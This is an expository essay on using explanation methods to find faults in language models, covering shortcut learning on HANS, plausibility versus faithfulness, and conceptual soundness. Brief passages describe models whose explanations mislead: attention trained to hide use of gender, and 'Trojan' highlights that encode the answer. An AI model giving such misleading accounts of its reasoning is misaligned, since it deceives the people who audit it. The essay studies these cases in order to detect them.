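# Using explanations to find faults in language models: conceptual soundness, plausibility and faithfulness

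## Explanation methods, language tasks and shortcuts

An explanation method is a procedure that gives an account of what led a language model to a particular output. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 such methods proposed by researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. People want explanations for different reasons. A hospital may want reassurance that a model reaches its answers sensibly, while a developer may want to find faults in how it does so.

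A small example shows how hard it can be to read an explanation for either purpose. The sentence "The doctors visited the lawyers" does not entail "The lawyers visited the doctors", because the first can be true when the second is false. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) examines a version of Google's 2018 model BERT that wrongly answers "entailment" to pairs like this one. It scores each word by how far the word pushes the model towards that answer. On a heat map of the scores, where darker shades mark larger values, the nouns that the two sentences share stand out as strong evidence for entailment.

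The heat map may mean that the model matches words and ignores who visited whom. But a model that handled word order correctly would also need the nouns to work out who visited whom, so dark nouns alone do not distinguish good reasoning from bad. The map could also misrepresent the model, because every explanation method rests on assumptions. Interpreting the map further requires some knowledge of the task and of how the method computed its scores. Test sentences on which matching words gives the wrong answer also help a great deal.

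### Three tasks

The example about doctors and lawyers comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. For example, "It rains heavily today" entails "it rains today". Most NLI datasets also have a label for contradiction and a neutral label for cases where the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

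Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. For example, "This movie is great. I love it." is positive. Single words are often enough to tell, but a model also has to handle negation, since "not" in front of "good" makes the opinion negative.

The third task, subject-verb agreement, tests only grammar. Given "The cat ___ cute", a model should prefer "is" to "are". Harder versions put a second noun between the subject and its verb. Lu and Datta used the test sentence "the surgeons that the chef owes ___ short", which is odd because a template generated it. The verb must agree with "surgeons", not the nearer "chef". This task has an advantage for finding faults because English grammar determines both the right answer and the word it should depend on, whereas in sentiment analysis people can reasonably disagree about which words should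 count.

### What the methods return

Suppose a sentiment model labels the film review above as positive, and someone wants to know why.

**Gradient saliency** measures how sharply the model's score for "positive" would change if the numbers that represent a word inside the model changed slightly. It gives each word a score, and "great" and "love" would probably score highest. Integrated gradients refines this method by adding up the slopes along a path from a blank input, called the baseline, to the actual review, so that the word scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two. The user has to choose the baseline, and it isn't obvious what a blank sentence should be.

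**Removal-based attribution** removes words and measures how the output changes. The simplest version hides one word at a time. Madsen, in *New faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of a review that a model rates 94% positive. Hiding one word lowers the rating to 90% and hiding another lowers it to 40%, so the second word gets a much higher score. LIME hides many random combinations of words and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, and the weights are the explanation. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a word over all combinations of the other words. The number of combinations grows so fast with the length of the text that in practice people sample them. The weakness of all these methods is that a sentence with words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the output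 may change even if the missing words didn't matter.

**Attention weights** are numbers that models such as BERT compute to set how much each position in the text draws on every other position. Much of their appeal is that researchers can read them off and plot them without further calculation. Researchers have long disputed whether a high weight means that a word influenced the output.

The methods so far are all forms of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. **Influential training examples** instead explain an output by pointing to the training data. Influence functions estimate which examples would have changed the output most if they had been missing from that data. A simpler method finds the training sentences that the model represents most similarly to the new one. Both methods return training sentences, such as "The movie is awesome",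 which may help the user find where in the data a fault came from.

Finally, a language model can write a **self-explanation**, a text that gives reasons for its own answer. Here it might write that "great" and "love" show the reviewer's enthusiasm. Self-explanations are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the way a model produces them doesn't guarantee that they describe the computation behind the answer.

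The methods also differ in the access they need. Gradients and attention weights require access to the model's internals. Removal-based methods require only running the model many times, and a self-explanation requires only asking it a question. The methods sometimes disagree. Madsen shows two of them ranking the words of the same review differently, and a user who sees both rankings cannot immediately tell which is more accurate.

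### Shortcuts, and a test for them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. NLI datasets contain many shortcuts, partly because of how people made them. For MNLI, a widely used collection with 392,702 training pairs, crowd workers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit the labels. They often used "not" or "never" when writing a contradiction, so these words predict that label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a very simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypotheses. It reached 54.3% on MNLI, where guessing among three labels gives about 33%. The classifier never saw a premise, so its score cannot come from determining whether one sentence follows from another.

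An ordinary test set will not expose this, because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same shortcuts. Researchers therefore use challenge sets, whose examples are built so that a model relying on a particular shortcut gets them wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built one for NLI called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that models trained on MNLI were relying on word overlap between the two sentences, and the training data supported this suspicion. Among MNLI's training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, they counted 2,158 that support the rule "overlap means entailment" and 261 that contradict it. The 261 are weak counter-evidence, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

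HANS targets three versions of the overlap rule, each a special case of the one before. The last two columns below give the accuracy of MNLI-trained BERT on pairs where the rule is right and on pairs where it is wrong.

| Rule | What it assumes | A pair on which it fails | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
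| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues generated the pairs from templates. For each rule, they used five templates that support it and five that contradict it, with 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns that could plausibly do, or undergo, what the verbs describe, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely because it was absurd, such as a book reading a student. Where a pair depended on a particular use of a verb, they chose verbs that occur in that use at least 50 times in the MNLI training set. Because "contradiction" and "neutral" are hard to tell apart in these sentences, they counted either answer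 as "non-entailment", which makes chance accuracy 50%.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, but on HANS it predicted "entailment" almost regardless of the correct answer. It got none right on pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctors and the lawyers. Three older models did worse than BERT on the examples where the rules fail, scoring between 1% and 11%. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, found a similar weakness. BERT with ordinary training averaged about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three groups of these examples, although the first figure varied widely between training runs.

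Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain BERT's errors. Three linguists averaged 97% on the sentences and crowd workers 76%, so they are harder than MNLI for ordinary readers. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), while BERT's errors fall almost entirely on one of the two answers. BERT also doesn't seem to lack the grammar. Earlier work had found it good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the information was probably available to the model and that training on MNLI had done little to make the model use it.

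They then added 30,000 pairs of the HANS type to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to essentially 100%. When they held some sentence types back from the extra training, BERT did well on several of them but scored 0% on passives that entail their active form ("The authors were supported by the tourists", so "The tourists supported the authors"). This was probably because the passives left in its training data were all cases of non-entailment, and BERT had learned a new shortcut from them in place of the old one. A good score on a challenge set is therefore weak evidence of a sound model once the training data resemble the test. A bad score fits the hypothesis that the model matches words, but accuracy figures do not show which parts of the input the model used. Somebody also had to suspect the shortcut before they could build the test.

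### Fine-tuned classifiers and general language models

The BERT in these experiments is a classifier. Google first trained it on a large body of text, mainly to fill in missing words. McCoy and colleagues then trained it further on MNLI, a step known as fine-tuning, so that it only scored three labels. Most of the early evidence about explanations comes from fine-tuned classifiers like this one. Subject-verb agreement is an exception, because researchers can test it without fine-tuning by having BERT fill in a missing verb.

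Today's general language models take an instruction in plain words and write an answer, usually with no training on the particular task. Whether a model counts as general or as a task-specific classifier depends partly on how it is used. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) turned Llama-2-7B, a general model, into an NLI classifier by adding a classification layer and fine-tuning it on MNLI. But a fault in a fine-tuned BERT may come from one narrow dataset, so a general model may not share it.

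The evidence on whether large language models still rely on shortcuts is mixed. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the models of the time on HANS pairs. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 100% right on the lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, 73.5% on the subsequence pairs and 80% on the constituent pairs. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 42.2%, 6% and 0.8%. Asked to reason step by step, Gemini-Pro wrongly judged that "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails "The professor recommended the bankers", and wrote that the two statements were "syntactically identical". That claim is plainly false, so here the self-explanation helps a reader find the fault.

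Those models are now old, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests of eight models, most of them much newer, are a useful update. They deleted every noun from the sentences. Models that answer directly, including a fine-tuned classifier for comparison, kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, showed little difference between the two (43% and 38%), though that is one model on 400 items per task. To rule out memory of the benchmarks, the researchers also had new pairs written, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. They still scored 93–98% on the intact pairs without those cues, so they can draw the inference without them.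 When a model labels an intact MNLI pair correctly, we can't tell from its accuracy whether it used the cues or drew the inference, because both lead to the right label.

Few explanation methods are available for some current models. A user who can reach a model only through a company's servers generally cannot compute gradients or read attention weights. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also could not get answer scores from Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7. Without those scores, a removal-based method can only detect whether removing part of the input changes the label. The user can still ask any of these models to explain its own answer, but such self-explanations have the least certain connection to the underlying computation.

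## Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a sentiment model labels a film review positive and an explanation highlights the word "great". If the model relied on that word, the explanation is both plausible and faithful. If the model relied on the length of the review instead, the explanation is just as plausible but unfaithful. A reader who sees only the review and the highlight can't tell which the model relied on.

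These definitions follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on how researchers should evaluate explanations. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can have one property without the other. A copy of all the numbers inside a model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could make sense of it. Someone could also ask readers which words they would rely on themselves, then present their answers as the explanation. The readers would find it perfectly plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

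Plausibility also depends on who is reading. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical diagnosis with an explanation full of technical terms. A layperson may find it convincing while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Some researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations, and others by comparing them with explanations people wrote. The comparison works badly on subjective tasks. Annotators of hate speech, for instance, can read the same text differently and give different reasons, so an explanation may convince one annotator but not match another's reasons.

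### Where the terms come from

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the term "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 book by Harrington and colleagues, which is about Harvey Friedman's research in mathematical logic. Lyu and colleagues cite the same book beside their definition. Logicians were already using the term in 1962, when Feferman, Kreisel and Orey published a paper on "faithful interpretations", which is covered in a 1975 review, *Steven Orey. Relative interpretations*. In logic, an interpretation translates one formal theory into the language of another, so that the second theory proves the translation of everything the first proves. The interpretation is faithful if the second theory proves a translated sentence only when the first theory proves the original. This standard is exact, and a mathematical proof can show that an interpretation meets it. Explanations of neural networks have no comparable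 standard. Research on them owes its use of the word more to the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, which Jacovi and Goldberg also credit.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, drew a similar distinction. "Descriptive" explanations match the model as closely as their format allows, while "persuasive" explanations match it less closely in order to suit the user. Herman worried about a feedback loop. People tend to trust models that fit their expectations, so researchers who score explanations by asking users reward those that agree with the users' possibly mistaken picture of the model. Other researchers then copy the methods that scored well. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Herman for both of their terms, although their bibliography marks the paper as withdrawn. The two pairs of terms differ slightly, because a persuasive explanation is by definition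 less faithful than it could be, while a plausible explanation can be entirely faithful.

The distinction mattered in a dispute about attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction, and they concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on the kind of explanation one wants. Some researchers want a plausible account, like the story a person tells to justify an action afterwards. For them, the existence of other accounts is not a problem, and the right test is to ask people. Researchers who want to know which words drove the prediction have more reason to worry, because many different sets of weights would fit it equally well.

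### Three hard cases

In a plain-language article about that work, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine an AI system that predicts rain. The system might explain a prediction by citing atmospheric pressure and cloud formations, or by claiming that the god of thunder is angry. The second explanation is absurd, but if the system bases its predictions on such a belief, that explanation is the faithful one, and the designer needs it to correct the system.

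An evaluator therefore can't reject an explanation as unfaithful, or accept it as faithful, merely because it is absurd. The example stipulates that the system relies on mythology, but in practice nobody knows beforehand what a system relies on. Lyu and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which an explanation shows a sentiment model relying on words like "the" and "a" instead of "awesome" and "great". The model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, or it may be using the right words while the explanation misrepresents it. Someone looking for faults needs to know which, because only in the first case is there anything in the model to fix.

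Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be an accurate account of the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome. The judge might rely on a prediction that came from, say, words indicating the defendant's race, whereas an absurd explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

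Parts of this scenario have happened in experiments. Lyu and colleagues report that Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to give very little attention to words such as "he" and "she" while it still used gender to make its predictions. A user who inspected the attention weights could wrongly conclude that the model was free of gender bias. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations for image classifiers, participants were convinced by 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions. This suggests that people often fail to notice an error when an explanation comes with it, although those explanations were not necessarily unfaithful.

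The last case is an explanation system, invented by Jacovi and Goldberg, that produces a heat map of the input text. When the model's answer is right, the map highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking maps and doubt the others, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. The maps help users judge whether an answer is right, much as a confidence score would, but the highlighted words and marks had no special role in producing the answer. A developer who thought the maps showed what the model relied on would conclude that punctuation causes its errors, and would try to fix a fault that does not exist.

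### Guidelines for evaluating faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed five guidelines, and these cases help to show the reasons for them. One is that researchers should state whether they are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, which is hard to fault. The other four exclude particular kinds of evidence, and each excludes too much if read literally.

Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline is that people's judgements of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness, since most people would mark down a faithful explanation that sounded wrong. They add that people cannot know whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. This is too strong, because a person can know one thing about a model without understanding all of it. Pruthi and colleagues knew that their model used gender, so they could tell that its attention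 weights were misleading. People can also compare an explanation with what a model does. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods that describe a model's internal features in words, cites a study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues in which people assessed whether a feature's effect on the model's outputs matched its description. The guideline should therefore exclude only judgements of how sensible an explanation sounds.

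Researchers should not use gold labels, the answers or highlights that people have marked as correct, to evaluate explanation methods. A method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and labels reflect what people think the model *should* do. If researchers scored methods by how well they matched human highlights, a method would score lower for revealing a shortcut. Still, correct answers can sometimes be evidence. Suppose a model picks the right verb form in thousands of sentences where only the subject predicts that form. The model must be using the subject somehow, so an explanation that gives the subject no weight is doubtful. This inference fails if another word also predicts the form or if the model often picks the wrong one. The guideline applies only to evaluating explanations, because deciding whether a *model* has a fault requires knowing the right answer.

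Researchers should not take it on trust that a model is "inherently interpretable", meaning that its design makes its workings visible. Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is attention, which some researchers considered inherently interpretable until others found reasons to doubt it. A very small model needs little checking. If an explanation lists all five rules of a five-rule decision tree, the explanation is the model. This is no longer true if the tree is simplified. Herman describes cutting a tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can read it, and the smaller tree will not always give the same answers. Labels on parts of a model can also be wrong. Subramanian and colleagues studied networks built from modules named for their jobs, and found that the modules did not always behave as their names implied.

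Finally, better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness, as the punctuation system shows. Jacovi and Goldberg call user performance "unrelated to faithfulness", but that depends on the task. Users of the punctuation system only had to judge whether answers were right. If they had to predict how an answer would change when the highlighted words were deleted, the maps would not help them. Such a task tests whether an explanation carries information about the model. But Lyu and colleagues point out that participants may fail it either because the explanation is unfaithful or because they did not understand it. Participants also find it hard to set aside their own view of the right answer.

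### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's "true reasoning process". They ask what such a process is and how to compare two of them, but don't offer an answer. They identify three assumptions behind the tests that researchers use, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption with the example of sorting algorithms. One algorithm may repeatedly swap neighbouring items while another splits the list and merges the parts, yet both always return the same sorted list.

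A model's outputs alone are not enough to identify its reasoning process. Its complete internal arithmetic is, but a record of it would be as unreadable as a copy of all the model's numbers. Useful explanations, such as "the model matched the words that the sentences share", give more detail than the outputs and less than the arithmetic, and researchers have not agreed on what level of description counts as the reasoning. Lyu and colleagues found that in practice people define faithfulness by whichever test they use, and that the tests often give conflicting results.

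In their 2021 follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg avoid some of this difficulty with a narrower definition, under which an explanation method is faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the model's decision. Faithfulness then concerns what the model *uses*, which can be much less than what it has learned, as BERT's errors on HANS suggested. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models represented the tense and number of words even though the task did not depend on them. Causes matter for finding faults because a developer mainly wants to know which features of the input would change the output.

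Even on the causal definition, no readable explanation is likely to be accurate for every input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information. They infer from the pigeonhole principle (if there are more items than boxes, some items must share a box) that the explanation must differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They consider it unproductive to keep publishing counterexamples to show that individual methods are unfaithful, because counterexamples will always exist. They recommend measuring *how* faithful a method is and asking whether that is enough to be useful.

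They suggest two ways to do this. Faithfulness could vary with the model and the task, so a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. It could also vary between inputs, so a user might trust an explanation of one decision even though the method fails on other inputs. They left the measures for others to develop.

The pigeonhole argument supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, "The model relied on the shared words" omits nearly everything about the computation but may still be correct. Experience gives better support for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since researchers have found inputs on which each of the popular methods fails. How much faithfulness is enough depends on the use. A developer can treat an explanation as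 a lead and check it by running the model on altered sentences. A judge who has a single prediction and cannot run the model needs an explanation that is correct for that prediction, which a good average score for the method does not guarantee.

### Faithful highlights that mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg had treated faithfulness as the central property of an explanation, but in a 2021 paper they argued that it is not sufficient. Their main examples are "select-predict" models, in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor gives an answer using only those words. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

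Jacovi and Goldberg invented this film review to show what can go wrong: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" predicts a negative review more strongly than "disappointed" does in the training data, and that the developers trained the selector to imitate highlights by people, who would avoid giving a country's name as a reason. The selector may then infer a negative label from "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor, which returns "negative", whereas the answer would be positive if the review were about Hawaii.

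The highlight is faithful in the accepted sense, since "disappointed" was the predictor's only input. But a reader will naturally assume that the model read the whole review, picked out what mattered and based its prediction on that. A developer who assumed this would think the model had given too much weight to "disappointed" and would miss its bias about Iran.

A selector can also pass on the answer through the pattern of the highlighting, for example by marking words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether such explanations could occur in real systems, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For one select-predict model on IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results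 for other combinations of model and dataset were much closer to chance, including one of 52% against 50%. The pattern therefore often carries some information about the answer, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the predictors used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg explain these failures with two ideas from social science. Causal attribution describes what led to what. Social attribution is the intention or purpose that an observer reads into behaviour. People make social attributions very readily. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions to simple moving shapes. An explanation can get the causes right and still mislead if readers supply the wrong purpose, as with "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for "aligned" faithfulness, in which the model works the way readers will assume from the explanation.

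Readers might take a highlight as a summary that the model made before deciding, or as evidence for a decision it had already made. A select-predict model trained on the task guarantees neither. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the predictor first answer from the full text. A selector then picks some words, and the system verifies that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlight is evidence only in the limited sense that its words are enough to produce the answer, even if they were not what produced it. In the review about Iran, the predictor might also return "negative" from "disappointed" alone, so the highlight would pass the check with the bias still hidden. Even an aligned explanation may therefore be of little use for finding this fault.

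More plausible highlights would not solve the problem, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People who ask for an explanation usually want to understand the decision, whereas a system trained to be plausible is optimized to persuade them that the decision was right. These goals conflict when the decision is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the result to an intentional lie rather than an innocent mistake. The comparison does not require the model to have intentions. In the Iran example, by choosing to train the selector on human highlights, the developers reward it for hiding the real cause.

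### What readers need

Explanations still have to take their readers into account. Almost any usable explanation of a large model needs some simplification, though Herman counted even that as a form of persuasion. The proposed remedy was for researchers first to produce the most accurate explanation they could in a given format, without simplifying it, and then to adapt it to the audience. They could test the accurate version without asking users, and anyone could see how much accuracy was lost in the adaptation. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, report a stronger claim by de Graaf and Malle that autonomous systems *must* communicate their goals and beliefs to people in natural language.

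In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call an explanation successful if it gives the reader an understanding of the model that further observations do not contradict. A reader who finds a contradiction revises that understanding and continues. They consider faithfulness "useful but not necessary" because it is only one way to reach such an understanding. This test depends heavily on how many cases the reader examines. Someone who never changes "Iran" to "Hawaii" could keep a mistaken understanding of that model indefinitely.

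Herrewijnen and colleagues add actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action. Their subject is self-explanations, which they describe as highly plausible and questionably faithful. They propose using language models to put the output of more faithful methods into plain words, much like Herman's adaptation step, with checks to catch anything the model distorts or makes up. They also propose having models produce arguments for people to weigh. For example, a doctor might receive evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide.

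They insist that actionability complements faithfulness rather than replaces it, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict for their own example, because the doctor can check the arguments against the patient's records. If the arguments are good, whether they describe the model's actual reasoning hardly matters to the doctor, though it does matter to a developer who wants to repair the model.

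Herrewijnen and colleagues have not tested their proposals. They suggest measuring actionability with experiments that test whether explanations improve people's accuracy and decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation system could do well in such an experiment, so researchers would have to check faithfulness separately before a developer could rely on the result.

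## Conceptual soundness

Plausibility and faithfulness are properties of an explanation. A developer with a faithful explanation still has to judge the model, and conceptual soundness is a standard for doing so. A model is conceptually sound to the extent that it relies on features appropriate to its task. If a faithful explanation shows that a sentiment model treats the word "Iran" as a sign of a bad review, the model is unsound in that respect, even if most of its answers are right.

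### Origins in bank supervision

Lu and Datta cite SR 11-7 for the term "conceptual soundness", guidance for American banks on the risks of relying on quantitative models, for example when they approve loans. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The regulators named three core elements of validating a model. Evaluating conceptual soundness means assessing the model's design and construction, including the evidence for its developers' choice of methods and variables. Ongoing monitoring means checking that the model still works as products, clients and markets change. Outcomes analysis means comparing the model's outputs with what happened. Even a bank whose model had predicted well was therefore supposed to examine the model's design. The regulators wanted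 the judgements behind the design to be consistent with published research and sound industry practice. They also wanted validators, in general, to have had no part in building the model and no stake in the result.

On 17 April 2026, SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, replaced SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). Validation still includes conceptual soundness, but the regulators now acknowledge that evaluating the theory behind a model is not always the most practical approach. They name interpretability measures and comparison with other models as alternatives. This brings them closer to Lu and Datta, who use explanations as evidence of soundness.

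The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They exclude generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", although they still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for them. Other AI models are in scope, so the guidance would probably cover a fine-tuned BERT classifier that a bank used to estimate risk, but not a general language model that answers customers' questions.

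### From chosen variables to learned features

The developers of a traditional credit model choose its variables and can write down their reasons. The features that a neural network relies on result from training rather than from anyone's choice. A validator who wants to know whether a sentiment model relies on the word "Iran" therefore needs some way to find out from the model, because the answer will not be in the documentation.

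TruLens is an open-source library of explanation methods for this purpose. The definition of soundness at the start of this section comes from *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022). In slides for their demonstration of the software, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) say that *accurate* explanations can help assess soundness.

Lu and Datta call a language model conceptually sound if it has learned the correct linguistic concepts. The general definition is slightly different because it concerns what a model uses, and a model can learn a concept without using it. This seems to have happened with BERT on HANS, since BERT had probably learned to tell subjects from objects but was still unsound as an NLI model. The general definition fits this case better, and Lu and Datta's own experiments measure what models use.

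### Accuracy, robustness, faithfulness and plausibility

Accuracy is about whether a model's answers are right, while soundness is about what those answers depend on. Lu and Datta examined a retrained BERT that was right about every pair like the doctors and the lawyers, but their scores suggested that it gave word order no more weight than before retraining. A sound model can also be inaccurate. For example, a credit model that uses sensible variables, such as income and debt, may predict badly after a sudden change in the economy.

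A model is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when the input changes in ways that should not matter. A sentiment model that looked only for the word "great" would be robust to typing errors in the rest of a review, but it would not be conceptually sound.

Faithfulness and plausibility are properties of the explanation, so they can vary while the model stays the same. In the thunder god example, the explanation is faithful but the weather system is unsound. An explanation can also seem implausible when the model is sound. In "the surgeons that the chef owes ___ short", "that" marks the start of the relative clause, and a model could well need it to work out that the verb belongs with "surgeons". Readers may still be puzzled to see it highlighted.

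### Whether soundness requires robustness

Datta and colleagues claim that a model cannot be conceptually sound unless it is robust to small adversarial changes, meaning changes chosen to make the model fail. In an image, such a change may alter the pixels too little for people to notice. Their slides use the example of a picture of a dog that a model labels "sports car". The argument is presumably that the change leaves every appropriate feature of the picture unchanged. The dog still has its ears and tail, so if the answer changes, the model must have relied on something else.

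This is a good argument for images, but it supports a weaker claim. Soundness is a matter of degree, and a model that fails on altered pictures may still rely mostly on appropriate features of ordinary ones. Datta and colleagues support their claim by comparing explanations of models trained with and without a robustness objective. Such a comparison can show that robust models tend to have more sensible-looking explanations, but not that soundness requires robustness. The bank regulators were more cautious in 2011, when they recommended checking how outputs respond to small changes in the inputs and treated an unexpectedly large response as a possible sign of an unstable model.

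The argument is much weaker for text, where a small edit can change the right answer. Adding "not" to a review may reverse its meaning, and a sound model's answer should then change too. Researchers can make smaller changes to the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but the altered numbers may not correspond to any word. A sound model should ignore any change that leaves the right answer the same, however large the change is.

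*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes two kinds of test that fit this requirement. Invariance tests change something that should not affect the answer, and sensitivity tests make the smallest change that should reverse the answer. But an analyst must decide what should be irrelevant before running an invariance test, so testing robustness this way can't replace a judgement about which features are appropriate.

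### Who decides what is appropriate

English grammar largely determines which features a model should use for subject-verb agreement, but not for sentiment analysis or NLI. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a general standard for tasks that require understanding language: no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the right label on its own. With two labels, the probability of label y given that word xᵢ is present, p(y | xᵢ), should therefore be 0.5.

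Their reason is that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. They argue that if the word predicts positive reviews in a dataset, this reflects how people write reviews, and a model that learns this correlation has not learned how language expresses sentiment.

Gardner and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how datasets come to violate the standard. Suppose a word would occur equally often in positive and negative examples, but the people making the dataset reject each negative example containing it with probability r and draw another. The positive share of the examples with that word becomes 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is one-half. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not correct it. If a word appears in 100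 examples and 55% of them are positive, that share is one standard error above 50% and could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 examples, the same share is ten standard errors above 50%, and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation.

Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to SNLI, an NLI dataset, and found that a very large number of words predicted a label, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there". They then tested ALBERT, a relative of BERT fine-tuned on SNLI, by giving it a single word in place of one sentence and leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it statistically with the 50 most weakly linked. The strongly linked words raised the model's probability for the label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are very unnatural. The model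 has evidently learned the associations, but it may give them little weight when the input is two full sentences.

Their standard is very strict if applied to models, since it would fault a sentiment model for treating "amazing" as evidence at all. They concede that using the word helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, and that the choice of what to call a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. They also mention an exception from the task of deciding whether a phrase belongs with a verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or a noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). If the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase almost always belongs with the noun, so a model that uses this pair has learned something true about English.

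Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the standard treats different cases the same way. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive reviews in a dataset whose reviewers like pizza. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" preserves the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

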